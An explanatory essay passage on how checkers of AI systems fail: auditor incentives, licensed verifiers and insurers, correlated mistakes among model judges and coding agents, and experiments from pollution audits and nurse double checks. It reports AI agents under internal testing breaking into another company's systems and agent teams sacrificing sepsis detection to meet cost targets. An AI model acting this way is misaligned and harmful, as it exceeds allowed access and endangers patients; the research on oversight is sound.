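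These figures depend on the strong assumptions that everybody knows about the fault and has the same stake in it, that one report is enough, and that nobody can see whether someone else has already reported. The last assumption wouldn't hold for hospitals with a shared public list of faults, because each could check the list before deciding whether to report. But sharing the burden of reporting doesn't always help. Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that silence still becomes more likely in larger groups when only one of the volunteers has to act.

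People also behave better than the equation predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

Assigning the duty to one person means nobody has to guess who will report. If all 200 hospitals know that one named pharmacist must report faults in the AI scribe, she can't expect anyone else to do it, and the others don't need to. In theory every fault then gets reported, but she may be ill or careless. If she fails to report one fault in ten and everyone else has stopped looking, a fault is more likely to go unreported than with ten uncoordinated volunteers. A named deputy who also fails one time in ten, independently, would reduce the chance of an unreported fault to 1%.

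*Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) later tested something close to an assigned duty, a game in which one player loses less by acting than the others do. The usual equilibrium of this game has an absurd implication, which Diekmann illustrated with three people watching someone drown. If only one of them can swim, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. In an experiment with 328 students in Mannheim, the players who would lose less were the ones more likely to act. When one player would lose 10 points by acting and the other 50, out of 100 at stake, 95% of the first kind acted and 19% of the second. If their choices were paired at random, about 4% of pairs would have no volunteer, compared with 15% when both players would lose 50 points by acting.

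Part of that improvement comes from the lower cost itself. When the costs were 40 and 50, about 18% of pairs would have had no volunteer, slightly more than when the costs were equal. So if one checker is only slightly better placed to act than another, that may not settle which of them should, and a regulator would do better to name someone.

### When an auditor would risk the client

A hospital pharmacist who reports a fault loses an afternoon. An auditor may lose her largest client.

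In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who might be able to prevent misconduct that they neither commit nor benefit much from. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. They are gatekeepers because they can withhold something the client needs, such as a signature. Liability is meant to make signing a false statement cost them more than angering the client by refusing.

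In a simplified version of the theory, an auditor who has found a fault reports it when

p × L > F

where p is the chance that someone exposes her silence, L is what she would lose if they did, and F is the value of the fees she would lose by reporting. Suppose that the fees are worth $5 million and exposure would cost her $20 million. If p is 10%, her silence has an expected cost of $2 million, so she keeps quiet. She would report only if p were above 25%.

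A second checker raises p. If the second has a chance r of finding and publishing the fault, the chance of exposure becomes

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With r at 30%, this comes to 37%, the expected cost of silence rises to $7.4 million, and the first auditor reports. Any r above about 17% would have been enough, so even a rather unreliable second checker can lead the first one to report.

Two auditors who use the same tools may be too similar to find many faults the other misses, but each can still expose faults the other hides. In the last section's example with a correlation of 0.44, the second checker caught only about half of the faults the first missed, but 94% of those the first caught. A checker can hide only the faults it has caught, so the second would catch most of what the first hid.

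However, the second checker must be willing to speak. If the developer pays both checkers and the numbers above apply to both, each does best to report if she expects the other to report, and to keep quiet if she expects the other to keep quiet. Since joint reporting and joint silence are both stable, hiring a second auditor on the same terms may change nothing, but hiring one who is paid by someone else could lead the first to report honestly.

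The condition can also fail because L is smaller than it looks. An audit firm with assets of $3 million can't pay $20 million, whatever a court orders. The partner who signs may also care more about this year's fees than about the firm's survival. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which took millions from the energy company Enron and signed its books. The risk of losing almost everything didn't deter Andersen, and the firm did not survive the scandal.

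If L is so large that auditors face ruin for approving a faulty system, and they face no penalty for rejecting a sound one, they will reject too many systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

### Who should choose and pay

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires its own auditor, so F is high and the developer can switch to another auditor. Reformers have proposed several ways to change this.

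Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, develop the idea that governments should license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of a given harm, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. Supporters argue that legislators understand the technology less well than AI companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date.

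In the United States, these bodies are usually called independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers who met a private body's standards from some lawsuits. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

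LawAI objects that under these schemes developers would typically still select and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would lose business to a lenient one, so competition could lower the standards it is supposed to improve. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays for getting it wrong.

The best reply is that a licence gives a verifier more to lose. An ordinary auditor caught hiding a fault might lose some clients, but a licensed verifier could lose its entire business. If that business is worth $100 million and the client's fees are worth $5 million, staying silent loses money on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 5%. The threat of losing the licence works on a verifier with dozens of clients, but there are only a few frontier developers. If one of them provides most of a verifier's income, its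 fees are worth nearly as much as the whole business, and the threat does little. The government must also be able to notice lax verification and be willing to revoke a licence when few other verifiers exist.

Fathom, a nonprofit that drafted model legislation for licensed verifiers, partly concedes the problem in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for them. Fathom would make verification compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, and says that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one". A supporter of licensed verifiers could go further and have a public body assign them, instead of letting developers choose, and pay them from a common fund, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. That would answer most of LawAI's objection without involving insurers.

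Insurers have a clear advantage over auditors, because an insurer that ignores a fault pays when the victims claim, even if nobody finds out that it knew. An auditor who hides a fault suffers only if someone finds out that she hid it. But an insurer has no reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, or about losses beyond the policy's limit. It also wants the developer's premiums, and it can protect its money by fighting claims as well as by preventing accidents. An employee of an AI insurance start-up, writing for LawAI, asked whether insurers will reduce harm or merely shield their clients with legal manoeuvres.

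Insurers may need independent verifiers to price AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers pulling back from AI risks, partly by excluding them from coverage, and says the loss data needed to price those risks doesn't exist yet. It recommends a national incident database, licensed verifiers and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. A 2026 opinion piece in Fortune supporting the FRONTIER Act argued that outsiders have no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge both the same, which gives neither a reason to improve.

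A salaried government inspector has no fees to lose. The usual worry is expertise, since the inspector depends on the developer for information and may have worked there or hope to. Governments can also be reluctant to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Its Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had expressed concern for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

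Trout (2024) proposed a public insurer with money at stake. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a government programme that covers disasters, and would pay according to the risk they create. The government would insure developers directly, rather than reinsure private insurers, so that it could influence developers' incentives. But Trout accepts that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the public insurer would have no more to lose from the worst risks than anyone else.

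| Who checks | What it risks by objecting | What it risks by keeping quiet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The client's fees | Reputation and lawsuits, if someone exposes it | The developer can choose a lenient one |
| Licensed private regulator | The client's fees, unless a public body assigns it | Its licence | Very few clients |
| Public inspector | Little money, perhaps a later job | Blame after a disaster | Less expertise, reluctance to act |
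| Insurer | The premium | Its own capital, up to the policy limit | Ignores harm that leads to no claim |

### Warnings and the power to stop

Even an honest checker with no fees at risk may keep quiet if she thinks speaking up won't help. To add this to the volunteer's dilemma, suppose the developer acts on a warning with probability a. The expected benefit of a report then falls from U to aU, and the chance that nobody reports becomes (K/(aU))^(N/(N−1)).

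Suppose there are again ten observers, and the burden of reporting is a tenth of the stake. If the developer must act on every warning, the observers together report 92% of faults, and the developer deals with all of those. If it heeds only one warning in five, the observers are discouraged and report only 54% of faults, so the developer deals with just 11% of all faults. If it heeds fewer than one in ten, reporting isn't worthwhile for any observer.

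Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this argument to institutions. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while that can still change the outcome, held by someone who must answer for failing to use it. A warning alone doesn't qualify. They observe that AI developers like to compare outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can escalate through a known series of responses, from a question up to an order. The milder responses work because everyone knows the stronger ones could follow. An evaluator with a desk in the developer's building and permission to publish has no such way to escalate.

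They would therefore pay evaluators from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. Concerns would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the last step, someone the laboratory can't dismiss could halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations depend entirely on regulations that require action after a worrying result, and that evaluators sometimes have an incentive to side with the AI companies against such rules.

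The counter-argument is that publicity can achieve much of what an order to stop would. A developer can ignore a private warning and lose nothing, but a published one reaches people with some limited power to act, such as hospitals that can cancel contracts and investors who can sell their shares. If releasing a model on time is worth $50 million and a public warning would drive away $200 million of business, the developer will fix the fault first, even without an order.

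Rosenbacke and colleagues accept part of this. They now ask laboratories only to publish information, including a record of who made each important decision and a line that the laboratory promises not to cross. A laboratory that then publicly crosses its own line at least has to explain itself. They also note that bank supervisors use their mildest powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and that the best sign of control is how many decisions change after a challenge, before anyone needs to stop anything. But supervisors have the strong powers in reserve when they use the mild ones, so the success of the mild powers doesn't show that publicity would work without strong powers behind it. The same is true of the New York clearing house, their historical example of banks supervising one another by agreement, because it could expel its members as well as publish what it found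 about them.

Publishing a warning is most likely to prevent harm when the people who hear it can act in time. If an auditor published the misread drug name, 200 hospitals could start checking that prescription by hand the same day. Customers can do nothing about a fault that causes harm before the developer has sold anything. Between May and July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Customers had no release to refuse, and only someone with authority over the tests could have stopped them.

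## Experiments on whether separate programs and models make the same mistakes

Theory can show how much shared misses matter, but experiments are needed to measure how often they happen. The first large experiment used ordinary software, and researchers have recently repeated it with AI.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. By the mid-1980s, a two-program form of this method controlled wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. The method's benefits depend on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

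Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all to the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked whether 15 geometrical conditions held, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, so that a single set wouldn't filter out the faults that several programs shared.

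Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a computer's rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities,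 so a common teacher can't explain them. The programmers gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are hard for everyone.

### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the programs small and the 200 tests inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-program experiment at UCLA, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

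Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA team's count of identical faults was a poor measure of joint failures, because two programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. They also pointed out that the UCLA team had not tested for independence, and that the students' programs were not poor. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen for their difficulty.

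They also doubted that more testing would have helped. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to uncover the faults that made programs fail together. One plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, an auditor who designs her own tests could miss the same cases as the developer, even if the two have never spoken.

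The critics had a point about students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this one application. But a NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the three former students, then examined 20 programs from four universities, produced by a method close to the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

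Majority voting can still greatly reduce failures when programs share some mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three that voted by majority failed on about 40. The programs' individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on about one in a million if the failures had been independent.

### Coding agents on the same task

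Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, with 23 models from several companies. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

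Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes enclose them. Models from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages, and the programs often failed on exactly the same inputs. The mistake affected about 420 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests had roughly an 8% chance of exposing it.

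Majority voting among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, a single bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake, and the worst group still failed 419 times.

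*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a broader test, in which 12 models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Among solutions that passed basic checks, the average solution was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five was correct 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution barely changed how often solutions failed together.

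### Models that give the same wrong answer

A program either passes or fails a test, but a model can answer a question wrongly in several ways. If two models give different wrong answers, cross-checking them at least reveals that there is a problem.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because examiners write some wrong options to be tempting. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same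 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65, though human ratings of CVs are themselves subjective.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

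similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with other developers' models, and still found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes.

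They then had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept mistakes they would have made too. An auditor who uses a model to mark a developer's model could therefore give it a better mark just because the two are alike.

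### A panel of nine AI judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

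The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of checkers. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

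Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges. The results were similar on two other sets of sentences and on a test in which the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation on that test was 0.44, the value that Ghanem and Al-Bander used in their model of audits.

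Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes, such as giving more weight to the more accurate judges. The most reliable of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated panel of independent judges.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, they are both right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.3% of the time. When they agree, the answer is wrong in only 0.4% of cases, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right.

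If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.44, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on the four-option test, then both are right 85% of the time and share a wrong answer 3% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong 3.4% of the time, about eight times as often as with independent errors. If the question is whether to approve or reject a release, there is only one wrong answer, so they are wrong in 5.5% of the cases where they agree.

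This is still better than the 10% error rate of a single model, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. But it is much weaker evidence than people may assume, and adding models doesn't necessarily make it stronger. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one must be wrong, however correlated their errors usually are. On Kohli's panel, the majority's accuracy fell from 91% to 63% when any model disagreed. A sensible auditor would send those cases to a person first, but would not treat the unanimous ones as settled.

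### What raises the correlation

Models from the same developer make more similar mistakes than models from different developers, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product labels for online shops, also compared models within and across families. The last column of the table gives the effective number of checkers for an unlimited panel in which every model comes from a different family.

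| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Most independent checkers an unlimited mixed panel could equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Chen, mixed easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared mistakes, since developers use much of the same public text. None of these researchers could test this directly, because they didn't know what each model was trained on. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' larger comparison, of 349 models, in which sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6.

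Evidence is mixed on whether more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Both 2025 studies found that they do, possibly because very weak models partly guess, so their mistakes overlap less. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on more distinctive sets of tests. The findings could both be true, because Nogueira and colleagues measured failures in code instead of multiple-choice answers and left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. It is too early to assume that progress in AI by itself makes models worse at checking one another.

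Difficulty also contributes to shared mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much. Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Part of that increase may arise because their measure grows with the number of tests, and they had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question that is easy for people may be hard for every model. Difficulty for the models themselves, which is what Eckhardt and Lee mean by the word, could therefore explain much more.

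Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and made the panel less accurate. Rewording the question barely changed the correlation.

### From test questions to audits

Most of these experiments used set questions with known answers. An auditor has to decide what to ask, often has no answer key, and may face a developer with something to hide. She can also request logs, interview staff or spend a week on one suspicious result, which a model taking a test can't do. A correlation of 0.4 between two models answering questions is therefore not an estimate of the correlation between two audit firms that use those models.

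The form of the question also affects the result. Chen looked at how often every available model is wrong at once, which limits what any vote can achieve. On multiple-choice science questions, this essentially never happened. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, all of them were wrong on ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one usually picks the right answer by chance. Searching for an unknown fault is more like writing an answer than choosing one, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel look safer than it would be in an audit. However, five AI judges marked the written answers, and their errors could be correlated too.

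Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The predicted and observed rates of shared failure are the same for two models but diverge as the group grows, so the limits of pairwise data that Toeda pointed out matter in practice.

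### Tests of remedies

Using different vendors is the easiest remedy to try. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, a vote among five solutions achieved 44% of the possible improvement when they came from a mix of models, up from 24% when they came from one model. But the single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 94% compared with 91%, probably because strong models supplied more of them.

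Chen found a similar conflict between diversity and quality. Across 455 trios drawn from 15 models, a majority vote was less accurate on average than the trio's best member, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. The gap was 10 percentage points on hard questions. When Chen chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 points on average. The advantage on competition mathematics was smaller and could have been due to chance.

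When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the panel's effective number of independent votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The best judges tended to fail on the same items. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt.

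It is also hard to predict which vendors' models will complement each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at about 0.90. Yet Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair on Kohli's panel, at 0.60. The model versions and tasks may explain the difference, and 62 tasks is a small sample. An auditor who wants complementary models would have to measure how much their errors overlap on the kind of fault she is looking for.

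None of these researchers paired a model with a rule-based checker and measured how many errors both missed. The closest evidence comes from the entry tests for the coding agents, in which a fixed program compared outputs with the right answers. Those tests and the basic checks before them excluded 21 of the 69 attempts, mostly attempts that had produced no usable program or one that crashed. Another 21 programs passed and later failed on rarer inputs. A rule-based checker shares none of a model's training, but it can find only the errors its test cases cover.

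Human reviewers seem to make more independent mistakes than models do, though the comparisons overstate their advantage. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be equivalent to 4 to 6 independent judges. But Kohli drew each person's answer at random from all the answers to that item, so the estimate doesn't account for people who habitually make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and errors are more correlated on questions whose outcomes surprise everyone.

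The correlation between a person's misses and a model's would be more useful for AI oversight, but neither comparison measured it. A person shares none of a model's components, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the two may still find the same cases hard. In a crossover study by Ong and colleagues, pharmacists working with a language model found more medication errors than the pharmacists or the model did alone, which suggests that the two don't miss all the same errors. If a person and a model each miss 10% of faults, the person would catch about half of the model's misses at a correlation of 0.44, and 72% at a correlation of 0.2.

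## Experiments on who pays the checker and who feels responsible

An auditor who finds a fault may not report it, and a team that learns of a fault may not fix it. Experimenters have tested the first problem by changing who chooses and pays the auditor, and the second by changing how a group divides responsibility.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get an audit every year. The plant chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors need certification, can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report.

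Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors weren't taking the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. When independent engineers re-measured the particles in chimney gases, 59% of their readings were over the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which let the plants pass and perhaps avoided suspicion.

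The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
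- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, but a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

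About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at those in the ordinary group. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

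Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator usually responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. So honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where somebody was likely to act on them. An honest auditor of an AI developer would probably also need a regulator, or at least some large customers, willing to act on her findings.

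### Which part of the reform mattered

Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Each part changed the auditor's incentives: reporting a fault no longer cost her the fee, the engineers made her more likely to be caught hiding one, and better pay gave her more to lose if she was caught.

The results give some clues about which parts of the reform mattered. Several audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution in the reformed group than in the other. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. Reported pollution also rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although there was no comparison group of plants that kept only the other three changes.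 Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

Italy has tested random assignment without the re-checks or the bonus. Italian mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 law replaced this choice with a lottery, which began in each town when its current auditor's term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns still waiting. The share of auditors serving a second term fell from 57% to 1%, and the share with a local politician's surname fell from 7% to 1%. Towns with randomly assigned auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

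The effect was larger in towns where the last auditor they chose was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. This fits the theory that auditors go easy on clients who might rehire them. But Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the honesty of audit reports. The lottery also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors, who account for much of the improvement in small towns. Larger towns, which could receive only experienced auditors, improved too, so the new auditors can't fully explain the effect.

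The two studies are strong evidence that letting the client choose and pay the auditor weakens audits. I expect it to weaken audits of AI developers too, because their auditors face the same temptation, but the 80% figure may not apply.

 

One reason is that pollution is easy to re-measure. The engineers could return to the same chimney with the same instruments. But if a second team fails to find a fault in an AI model, that doesn't show whether the first team was honest. Planting faults would be a better test. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes what the monitor is meant to measure and sees whether the monitor reports the change.

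A lottery is also harder to run with few participants. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Frequent rotation would be wasteful if an auditor needed months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. The central fund is the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy, but by itself it would leave a developer free to reward a lenient auditor with other work.

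### Two nurses and one dose

Checkers can also fail each other when nobody is paying them to stay quiet. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double checking prevents errors.

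Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a later trial she led in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared simulated doses containing planted errors. Sometimes one nurse checked alone, and sometimes two checked separately. Single nurses found 66% of the errors and pairs found 78%. If both nurses in a pair had kept up the 66% rate and missed errors independently, they would have found 89%, so the second nurse added only about half the expected improvement.

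Some errors may have been hard for both nurses to catch. But Westbrook also found shirking, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. For them, adding a second nurse had no clear benefit. Experienced nurses found 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs.

Nurses on real wards rarely check each other's work even this independently. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required independent double checks for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 received one. In most of the other cases, one nurse told the other something about what she should find, such as the drug's name. Among the doses that required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they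 didn't.

When the policy left the decision to the nurses, the doses they chose to double-check had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they decide it is needed, although the doses they chose could have differed in other ways. Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months.

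An AI audit takes much longer than a medication check, and the auditor puts her firm's name on the result, so social loafing may be weaker than on the wards. The loss of independence seen there is more worrying, because an auditor who starts by reading the developer's own test report is in much the same position as a nurse who has just heard the name of the drug. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to record some findings before they see anyone else's.

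### AI teams with nobody in charge of safety

AI agents have no fees to lose, but teams of them can also neglect safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the results showed which goal the agents sacrificed.

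With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The second job was a news recommender that had to limit misinformation while attracting views. On this job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone, or testing a team on only one job, would therefore have been a poor way to predict how a team would behave on a different job.

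To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. The model had to support each finding with a quotation. On the sepsis job, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

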